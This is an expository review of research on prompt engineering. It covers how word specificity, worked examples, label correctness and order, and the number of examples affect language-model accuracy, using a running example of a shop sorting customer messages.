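A writer can also use more specific words without changing a prompt's content. Schreiter tested this in an October 2024 master's thesis, *Prompt Engineering: How Prompt Vocabulary affects Domain Knowledge*, using questions in science, medicine, law and school maths. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2, Granite 13B and Flan-T5-XL.

Software replaced a third, two thirds or all of the replaceable nouns or verbs in the prompts with more general or more specific ones. It ranked the words with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, so "poodle" scores as more specific than "dog". Schreiter then correlated the prompts' average specificity with accuracy for each combination of model, benchmark and word type.

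Only 5 of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, all of them negative. One was for nouns and four were for verbs. Three of the verb correlations, between −0.78 and −0.89, came from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24, so it is unlikely to explain the pattern for verbs, although each correlation rests on only ten data points.

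But the substitutions often changed the question's meaning. One legal question concerned a dog breeder's false "representation" that a puppy was a basset hound, and the more general version replaced "representation" with "psychosexuality". The software identified the intended sense of a word only about 79% of the time. More general nouns also lowered accuracy, and they caused Mistral Large 2's largest drop, about 15%. The results are stronger evidence that wrong words lower accuracy than that precise words lower it.

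Schreiter also concluded that there is an optimal range of specificity, but based this on which level had the most correct answers rather than the highest share of correct answers. If most questions have a medium level of specificity, most correct answers will too, even if specificity has no effect on accuracy.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied wording on a much larger scale in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, including paraphrases, vaguer versions, and versions with irrelevant background or typos. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, originals included, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

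Instructions with higher average scores also had more stable scores across their 11 versions. The fitted line was

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

and it accounted for 70% of the variation in average scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but some of it follows from how the two measures work. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 35, that single failure lowers the average from 90 to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary.

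The instructions with high, stable scores more often contained technical terms, such as "algorithm", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". This could simply reflect which topics Qwen-plus handles well. The researchers therefore built a program that adds such terms and directions to prompts, and tested it on 2,000 samples for each of six tasks. The table shows the judge's scores.

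| Task | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Maths | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Scores became more stable in every task, but average quality fell in health and creative writing, the two tasks with the largest relative gains in stability.

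Besides sharpening the vocabulary, the program could also add requirements the user never had. In the researchers' own example, it rewrote a request for a Python function to sort a list so that it named QuickSort, a particular sorting method. The resulting programs vary less because the rewritten prompt specifies the method, but QuickSort may be a poor choice, since Python's built-in sort is usually better.

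## What worked examples tell a model

A worked example shows a model an output that meets a requirement, rather than describing the requirement as an instruction does. Researchers call a model's ability to pick up a task from such examples "in-context learning." The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect its outputs only while they are in the prompt.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of information in a worked example. The shop's mixer example ("The mixer stopped working after a week. Please refund me.", labelled "fault") contains all four.

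| Kind of information | In the mixer example |
|---|---|
| Output format | One word follows each message |
| Allowed labels | "Fault" is one of them |
| Kind of input | Short, informal messages about kitchen appliances |
| Rule linking input to output | A broken item counts as a fault even if the customer wants a refund |

A worked solution also shows which steps to take and in what order. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained very small models on fragments of longer calculations and tested them on the whole calculations. The models got individual values right without examples, but almost never produced the right sequence of steps. When the prompt included worked solutions, they copied the sequence and filled in the new values.

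### Examples as evidence about the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues argue that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt is a by-product of learning to predict text. A document usually keeps to one subject and form, so a model predicts the rest better if it can infer early what kind of document it is. In short biographies, for example, a nationality often follows a name. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

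On this account, the model spreads its probability over the tasks that the prompt could be showing:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Each example changes the second factor by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of one reading over another by the ratio of the example's probability under the first reading to its probability under the second.

Suppose the shop's prompt doesn't state the refund rule, and the model gives a 20% probability to the intended reading, "broken items are faults". The remaining 80% goes to "refund requests are billing". If an example like the mixer message is four times likelier under the intended reading, then after n such examples

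odds of the intended reading = 0.25 × 4ⁿ

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Probability | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

The toaster example, in which a customer disputes an invoice, has the label "billing" under both readings. It multiplies the odds by 1, so even a hundred such examples would leave the probability at 20%. An example about a broken item and a refund is more informative than any number of examples that fit both readings.

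This idealized calculation predicts that accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, that the order of the examples doesn't matter, and that enough informative examples overcome any initial preference, except that a reading that starts with zero probability stays at zero because the calculation only multiplies it.

Xie and colleagues tested their account on small models trained on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. The models failed on patterns that were absent from their training data and so had a starting probability of zero under their account.

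But the same models also departed from the idealized calculation. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, a few examples gave worse results than none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar structure interferes at first, since ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

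*AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models break another rule of Bayesian learning, known as the martingale property. Under this rule, a learner's current probability must equal the average of its possible probabilities after the next example, weighted by how likely each one is. In the shop's case, suppose the intended reading has a probability of 50%, and the next message about a broken item has an 80% chance of the label "fault" under that reading and a 20% chance under the other. The two possible labels are then equally likely. "Fault" would raise the probability to 80% and the other label would lower it to 20%, which average 50%. Because language models violate this rule, Bayes' rule does not describe exactly what they compute, though it is still a good guide to which examples are informative.

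### Whether the labels have to be right

Examples can help a model even when their labels are random, which suggests they do more than show it a rule. Min and colleagues replaced the labels in 16 examples with random ones and tested six models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The models ranged from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of the original GPT-3. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points and remained much higher than with no examples. Removing the other kinds of information usually lowered accuracy more.

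| Change to the examples | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the allowed set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random English words as labels | A further 5 to 16 points lower with standard scoring |
| Unrelated sentences as inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in most tests |
| Only the inputs, or only the labels | Close to using no examples, or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly helped these models identify the task and did little to teach them the rule, because the models already associated praise with the word "positive". This explanation applies better to public benchmarks than to the shop. A model probably associates invoices with "billing" already, so shuffled labels might do little harm there. But it cannot have learned the shop's refund rule in pretraining, and shuffled labels would hide that rule.

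The average also hid large differences between datasets. On one financial news dataset, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the question and found that the insensitivity to labels did not hold in all experimental settings.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. They also measured the probability of the correct label, which can fall far before the model's choice changes. Random labels almost always lowered this probability on tasks where correct examples helped. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On news classification, the probability it typically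 gave the correct label fell by more than half.

A later study attributes the earlier result partly to measuring only accuracy and label choices, with just 16 examples. Only one of the models tested in the earlier study had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models reacted more strongly to wrong labels.

Kossen and colleagues then built a task that no model could have seen in training, in which the model had to identify which of two of the researchers had written a private message. All but one of the models did better than chance, so they must have learned the difference between the two writing styles from the examples.

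A harder test reverses the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt is marked "negative" and vice versa. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tried this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), with 16 examples of each label. Measured against the true labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its original answers. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance.

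Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow reversed labels. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% with reversed labels, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen both a model's ability to learn a rule from examples and its reliance on a label's ordinary meaning, the second more than the first.

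Kossen and colleagues agree that models can partly learn reversed labels, but they found that confidence levelled off below its normal level even as they added more examples. The simple Bayesian calculation doesn't predict this limit. Explaining the reversal in the instruction helped at first, but stopped helping once the prompt held many examples. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" were easier to learn than reversed ones. If a shop's category differs from the ordinary meaning of the category's name, a neutral name may therefore work better.

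These studies used models from 2023 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from models that take images as well as text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on edited pictures, including one of a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, models often answer "2", as they would for a normal bird. The researchers then added 16 worked examples with other pictures and balanced labels.

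| Model | Gain on edited pictures | Gain on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 27.2 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 15.1 points | −1.6 points |

The gains came almost entirely on pictures where the usual answer was wrong. If the examples had taught only the answer format, both kinds of picture should have benefited about equally, so the examples seem to have shifted the models from recalling typical facts to examining the picture. In the counting task, however, accuracy on normal animals fell by 6 to 7 points. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and shuffling the labels made little difference to small models, much as Min and colleagues had found for text.

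Whether correct labels matter thus depends mainly on the model's size and whether it has already learned the rule. Prompt writers should assume that a current large model will learn from a mislabelled example.

### Whether instructions and examples have the same effect inside the model

"Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals specify the same task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, examined whether the two also produce the same internal activity. They looked at attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their method, which they adapted from earlier work on examples, extracts a "function vector" that represents the task:

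1. Run the model on prompts that specify the task, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Run it on uninformative prompts, such as examples with shuffled answers. Replace one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Take the 20 heads with the largest effects and add up their recorded averages.

Adding the resulting vector to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without being told what it is. For instance, the model becomes more likely to follow "Egypt" with "Cairo". Davidson and colleagues showed that vectors from instructions also work. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on bare inputs from below 20% to above 50%.

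Instructions and examples mostly involved different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 4 of the top 20 were the same, and in Llama 3.2 3B, 7 of 20. This is still far more than chance, since Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and two unrelated sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average (20 × 20 / 1,024). The two ways of specifying a task therefore share some heads but are not interchangeable.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which supports the common practice of giving a model both an instruction and examples. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger signal rather than additional information.

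Vectors from examples worked well in both base and instruction-tuned models, while vectors from instructions were much more effective after instruction tuning. This fits the general pattern that base models respond better to examples than to commands. The tasks were simple, and the main models had at most 8 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues also caution that a shared representation might exist in a form their method cannot detect.

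### Order, label frequency and recency

Examples also convey things their writer didn't intend. If three of the shop's four examples have the label "billing", a model may treat "billing" as the likely answer to any message. Kossen and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2021), who found that models favour labels that are common in their training data and labels that appear often near the question. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2022), who showed that the order of the examples can change the result.

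Kossen and colleagues found a similar recency effect for the rule itself. They gave models a run of examples with normal labels followed by the same number with reversed labels, or the other way round. The models leaned towards whichever rule came last, whereas a learner that weighed all examples equally would respond the same way to both prompts. Adding corrected examples after outdated ones may therefore partly work, but deleting the outdated ones is safer.

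Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called calibration. It measures the model's general preference by running the same prompt with an input that contains no information, such as "N/A". It then divides the probability of each label for the real message by its probability for the empty one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is an invented case with two labels:

| | Billing | Fault |
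|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability for the kettle message | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second row divided by first | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Before calibration, the answer is "billing", because the prompt favours "billing" even when there is no message. The kettle message moves the probability towards "fault", which becomes the answer after calibration.

Calibration has drawbacks. If 70% of the shop's messages are about billing, the model's preference for that label is justified, and removing it may create errors. The method also needs the probability of each label, which many services don't provide. For a reasoning model, that probability depends on the reasoning it writes before the label, so a single empty input is a poor measure of its general preference.

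Balancing the labels is simpler, and Wang and colleagues did so to rule out label frequency as an explanation for their results. The last example in a balanced set may still influence the output. Four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so it is more practical to test a few random orders and see whether accuracy changes.

### When correct examples lower accuracy

Even correct, balanced examples can do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (May 2026), Qiu, Peng and colleagues gave models 32 examples of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They edited some of the reviews to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match, so every example was still correct. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative).

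The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews, averaged over 100 random choices of examples. In the last column, neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced all the reviews in the examples.

| Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | All examples edited | All examples irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
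| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The first five models did worse with correct but edited examples than with no examples or with sentences about the sun. The largest recent models were almost unaffected. The scores without examples imply that the test used only about 110 reviews, but the losses in the smaller models are far too big to be noise.

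Qiu and colleagues explain the harm as a shift in the evidence. The model infers the kind of input as well as the rule from the examples, and examples full of negation suggest a different kind of input from plain reviews. On the Bayesian account, if "wonderful" appears only in negative examples, then "words of praise mean negative" fits them as well as "judge the meaning of the whole sentence" does. The first rule gives the wrong answer on a plain review.

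The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from testing the same prompts on edited reviews. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on these reviews was 88.7% with edited examples, 48.0% with ordinary examples and 93.6% with no examples. Ordinary examples are therefore just as capable of doing harm when the new input contains negation and the examples do not. The explanation fits the smallest models less well, because edited examples lowered the scores of Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B even on edited reviews.

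Most models lost less accuracy on reasoning tasks. For logic puzzles, the researchers added distracting facts to all eight examples and shuffled the premises, but left the worked reasoning and answers unchanged. On the hardest puzzles, Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above the 56.5% it scored without examples, and Qwen3.5 27B lost only half a point. When the examples for complex maths problems contained irrelevant numbers, Llama 2 7B fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions lost nothing.

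A prompt in which every example is unusual is an extreme case. When a quarter of the film reviews were edited, no model lost more than 1.5 points, and when half were edited, the largest loss was 5 points. A few unusual examples among ordinary ones are therefore a small risk, at least on an easy task.

The position of the edited examples also affected scores, but the effect varied by model. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the edited examples came last and 72.9% when their positions were random. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when the edited examples came first. A rule such as "put the best example last" may therefore help one model and hurt another.

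### Choosing examples

One common way to select examples is to search a large collection for those most similar to each new input, which should help keep the examples and the input of the same kind. Other methods aim for a varied set that covers the range of likely inputs. But similarity in wording is an imperfect guide. The edited film reviews shared most of their words with the originals, and when Qiu and colleagues replaced the originals with them, a standard keyword search still chose 93% of the same top eight examples, so such a search would do little to filter out the harmful ones.

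A more direct approach is to measure what each example contributes:

usefulness of an example = error rate without it − error rate with it

A positive result means the example helps. The result depends on the other examples in the prompt, because a second mixer message adds less than the first. It also depends on the test inputs. Qiu and colleagues found that the same examples could help on one kind of review and hurt on another. The shop should therefore test its examples on a sample of the messages it receives, including rare ones such as a refund request for a broken kettle.

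## How many worked examples to give: none, one, a few or hundreds

GPT-3 generally did better the more worked examples its prompt contained. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions, Brown and colleagues measured its accuracy at 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. GPT-3 was a base model, so the examples had to convey the task. An instruction-tuned model gets the task from the instruction, so examples add less.

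This doesn't mean instruction tuning made models worse at using examples. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. With 3,850 examples in the prompt, the base version got 33.9% right and the instruction-tuned version 80.8%. With one to five examples per category, the base version did little better than guessing.

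### None to eight examples on news articles

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (July 2026), Dwivedi and Soni had five instruction-tuned models sort 200 news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category using the same formula as Ask-F1, and averages the four results. A perfect score is 1.

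| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

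One example greatly raised Llama 3.1 8B's score, while two examples lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by more than a quarter. Both changes are far too large to be noise from a sample of 200 articles. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini were not statistically significant, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

Their first scoring program gave Llama 3.3 70B a much lower score than this. The model often wrote a sentence instead of only the category. With five examples, the program found no category in 76% of the model's outputs, and the score was 0.256. A corrected program, which searches the output for a category name, raised that score to 0.785. Without examples, the correction raised the score from 0.796 to 0.907.

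The corrected scores may still be too low, because every output stopped after 20 tokens and some apparent misclassifications could be unfinished answers. Dwivedi and Soni quote a typical long answer from this model, which names the category only at the end, after the cut-off. Their corrected program also accepts the first category name it finds, in any capitalisation, so it would count an unfinished sentence about "business leaders" as the answer "business", even if the model was about to name a different category.

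The choice of examples could also have affected the curves. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set, ordered by category, so another set might have given different results. Fewer than four examples cannot show all four categories, and a model may favour the ones shown. This might explain why Llama 3.3 70B's score partly recovered between two and five examples. It can't explain why all three Llama models still scored well below their best with eight examples, enough to include two from each category.

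Dwivedi and Soni suggest that Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed at eight examples because the longer prompt overwhelmed the model. That seems unlikely, since the same model sorted bank messages with 82.3% accuracy when Upasani and colleagues gave it 5,390 examples. The cause remains unclear. Dwivedi and Soni's study is good evidence that the best number of examples differs between models, but weak evidence for any particular number.

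### What the label of a single example does

A one-shot prompt shows the model only one label, which can bias its answers. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, measured this effect in five open instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. For example, "I never knew the man" contradicts "I knew him and liked and respected him".

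The researchers used three benchmarks. MNLI has three labels: entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and SciTail draws on science exams. QNLI and SciTail each have two labels.

An example labelled as entailment gave the best one-shot score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and its advantage over the other labels was statistically significant in six of them. Mistral 7B showed no significant effect on any benchmark. Dikaios and colleagues suspect that entailment examples give a model more useful information, but they did not test this explanation.

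The example's label also changed how often models gave each answer. Dikaios and colleagues measured the smallest share of answers that would have to change to match the true label proportions. For Llama 3.2 3B on MNLI, this was 26% with no example, 28% with an entailment example, 32% with a contradiction example and 61% with a neutral one. The share varied much less for Gemma 2 9B, rising from 1.4% with no example to between 6% and 12% with one.

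Adding examples affected Phi-4-mini the most. With one example on MNLI, it gave nearly every pair of sentences the same label. Its score stayed low with up to five examples, but with 15 it was almost as high as Gemma 2's. The table shows macro-F1 on MNLI without examples and under each model's best prompt.

| Model | No examples | Best prompt | Examples in the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.395 | 0.454 | 1 (entailment) |
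| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.634 | 0.686 | 1 (entailment) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.687 | 0.718 | 10 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.508 | 0.806 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.799 | 0.809 | 15 |

These gains are probably slightly overstated, because Dikaios and colleagues chose the best prompt using the same questions they scored it on. They also compared the probabilities of the labels instead of having the models generate answers, which can exaggerate the effect of a prompt.

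One study concludes that using more than a small set of examples generally brought no further gain. Its results only partly support this, since 7 of the 15 best prompts contained 10 or 15 examples. In some of those cases, though, a prompt with very few examples came a close second.

The only example in the shop's one-shot prompt is a billing message, so the prompt could make the model choose "billing" too often or, as with some of these models, skew the labels in a less obvious way. The shop can check by comparing how often the model gives each label with how often staff do. With only four categories, the shop can easily avoid the problem by including one example of each.

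### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Researchers could try far more examples once models accepted very long prompts. According to *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Agarwal and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of many-shot prompting in 2024 and found substantial gains from hundreds of examples. But Dikaios and colleagues cite *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) as evidence that adding examples does not consistently help, especially in smaller models, and that too many can obscure the informative ones.

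Upasani and colleagues measured how accuracy on the bank messages changed as they added examples. They stopped at 70 per category, or 5,390 in total, because the prompt then filled Llama 3.1 8B's limit of 128,000 tokens. Accuracy rose steadily and levelled off at around 50 to 70 examples per category. Going from 50 to 70 raised it from 80.8% to 82.3%, which is less than the 2 to 3 points by which it varied when they shuffled the examples.

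Examples in this test average about 24 tokens each, so the last 1.5 points of accuracy required roughly 37,000 extra tokens for every message sorted. The prompt was full by then, so the test did not measure how more examples would have affected accuracy.

A small number of well-chosen examples worked just as well. For each new message, the researchers had software pick the most similar example from each of the 77 categories. Those 77 examples gave an accuracy of 83.4%, slightly higher than 5,390 random ones, with about a seventieth of the tokens. But when the software picked the 70 most similar examples from each category, accuracy fell to 67.4%, 15 points lower than with the same number chosen at random.

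Llama 3.3 70B did better than the 8B model with a few or a moderate number of examples. The smaller model caught up as more examples were added, and the larger one got worse at the maximum number.

Upasani and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 examples on other tasks. Most scores below are percentages of answers that match exactly. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

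| Task | No examples | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Extracting facts (SWDE) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

The first four examples produced nearly all of the gain on every task where examples helped. Going from 4 examples to 32 added at most 3.5 points and lowered the score on the graduate-level questions. The jump on ARC-Challenge, from 39% to 94%, is too big to come from science learned from four examples, but four examples can show a model how to write an answer that an exact-match scorer accepts. The large gains in extracting facts may have a similar cause, since those tasks also need answers in a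 particular form.

On some tasks, accuracy falls well before the prompt reaches the model's length limit. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, gave up to 1,300 solved maths problems to versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which accept prompts of up to a million tokens. Accuracy rose, peaked and then dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, though the 14B model held up better.

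Hu and colleagues also compared putting examples in the prompt with further training on the same kind of data. Three examples in the prompt did as well as training on 5,000. The trained models kept improving with more data, while results from prompting got worse with more examples. Someone with thousands of examples may therefore gain more by training a model on them than by pasting them into every prompt.

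### Choosing the number for each question

Long prompts also take longer to process. The model compares each token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The stored results also take up memory. Ou and colleagues ran out of memory with 1,024 examples on five of the seven tasks they gave Qwen2.5 7B, even though each processor had 64 gigabytes.

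Their method, AdapShot, picks the number of examples separately for each question:

1. Rank the available examples by their relevance to the question.
2. Put the top few in the prompt and ask the model whether it is confident enough to answer.
3. Compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If they are close, add more examples and ask again.
4. Once one of the two is clearly more probable, have the model answer with the examples in the prompt at that point.

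For a history question in their paper, the two probabilities were still too close with 24 examples but far enough apart to pass the test with 28. A clear "No" also ends the search, because the method measures only the gap between the probabilities.

The table shows the percentage of exactly matching answers from Qwen2.5 7B. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and MathQA consists of maths word problems.

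| Examples | QNLI | PIQA | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 29.8 | 45.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 35.0 |
| 256 | 78.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| 512 | 76.8 | 52.2 | 58.1 | 23.2 |
| 1,024 | 66.7 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdapShot | 82.5 | 59.9 | 64.9 | 52.4 |

No fixed number of examples was best for every task. On GSM8K, 8 examples were much worse than none, and 512 was the best fixed number. On MathQA, however, 512 examples gave less than half the score of 256.

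But QNLI has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 20.3% without examples implies that many outputs were not in the format the scorer expected. Part of the early rise therefore comes from the model learning the answer format, and some of the later falls could come from the model losing it again. On easy science questions, a Pangu model with 1 billion parameters fell from 67.9% with 8 examples to 18.2% with 128, which is also below what guessing usually scores there.

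AdapShot did better than every fixed number of examples on all seven tasks with Qwen2.5 7B. It was also 5.25 times as fast on average as always using 512 examples. Most of the speedup comes from shorter prompts. AdapShot also stores the model's computations for each example for reuse, but this reduced the running time by only 3% to 11%.

AdapShot chooses which examples to use as well as how many, so the relevance of its examples may explain part of its higher accuracy. Ou and colleagues checked this by having a keyword search pick 256 or 512 examples for each question, and AdapShot still scored higher on the three tasks they tried. But on QNLI with Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 51.2%, below the 51.7% from eight fixed examples and the 57.9% from 512.

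### Worked solutions for models that already reason

Researchers used to add worked solutions to prompts because models rarely wrote out good reasoning on their own. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined whether newer models still benefit. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

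At first, prompts with eight worked solutions scored higher on GSM8K than the prompt without examples, because the scoring software took the last number in an output as the answer and often misread boxed answers. The worked solutions led models to end with a plain number that the software could read. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the prompt without examples did best.

They then tried seven ways of choosing the eight solutions, including by similarity, variety and complexity. With corrected scoring, recent models mostly did about as well as they did with the zero-shot prompt, or worse. Varying the number of solutions improved GSM8K scores in a few cases, but only by about 0.2 points.

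Three older or weaker models (LLaMA 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B) still did significantly better with worked solutions, even though the scoring no longer penalised their format. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without any. Earlier studies that found large benefits from worked solutions were therefore correct for the models of the time.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the traditional solutions were too basic for the newer models by trying solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These worked better than the traditional ones, but in most settings they still brought little or no gain over the zero-shot prompt. They occasionally beat it, as when Qwen2.5 72B received six Qwen2.5-Max solutions for MATH.

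Replacing half the words in the solutions with "XXX" usually did little harm either, especially in the 72B model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their own error counts suggest otherwise. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these were on the same problems. Adding the examples fixed 92 errors and introduced 91 new ones, so it changed whether the answer was right on 14% of the test while leaving overall accuracy almost the same.

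Upasani and colleagues found a similar limit on GPQA Diamond. Llama 3.3 70B improved with up to four worked solutions, then levelled off and got worse. The solutions came from the same set of 198 questions as the test, which should have favoured the longer prompts if it had any effect. Each solution was about 460 tokens long, so 32 of them took up 14,700 tokens.

Cheng and colleagues tested no reasoning models. In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek advises against few-shot prompts because they consistently lowered the model's performance. It recommends describing the problem and the output format instead.

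### When the rules are unfamiliar

A model that can already solve school maths problems may not need worked examples of them, but examples could still help with rules that weren't in its training data. Two studies from 2026 tested this and got opposite results.

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on football shootouts with altered rules. In one version a team scores by missing the net, and in another the team with the fewest points wins. For each question, the model read a commentary on ten shots and named the winner. Each model answered 100 questions under each of seven sets of rules, first without examples and then with three solved ones.

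Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 81.8% when the prompt contained examples. The two reasoning models answered everything correctly without examples. With examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules, and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra between 94% and 100%. Gemma 2 27B fell from 48% to 7% under the rule that rewards misses. Accuracy sometimes rose, as with GPT-4.1 mini, which went from 78% to 98% when the fewest points won.

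The comparison was not quite fair because the few-shot questions came from the half that models had found harder in the zero-shot test. This can explain only part of the loss. Even if every zero-shot error had been in that half, the average zero-shot score on it would have been 89.2%, still 7 points above the score with examples. The reasoning models made no errors in the zero-shot test, so harder questions probably don't explain their losses.

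Albright and colleagues do not know why the examples made the results worse. The solved questions may have led models to go straight to an answer, despite the instruction in the prompt to work out their reasoning.

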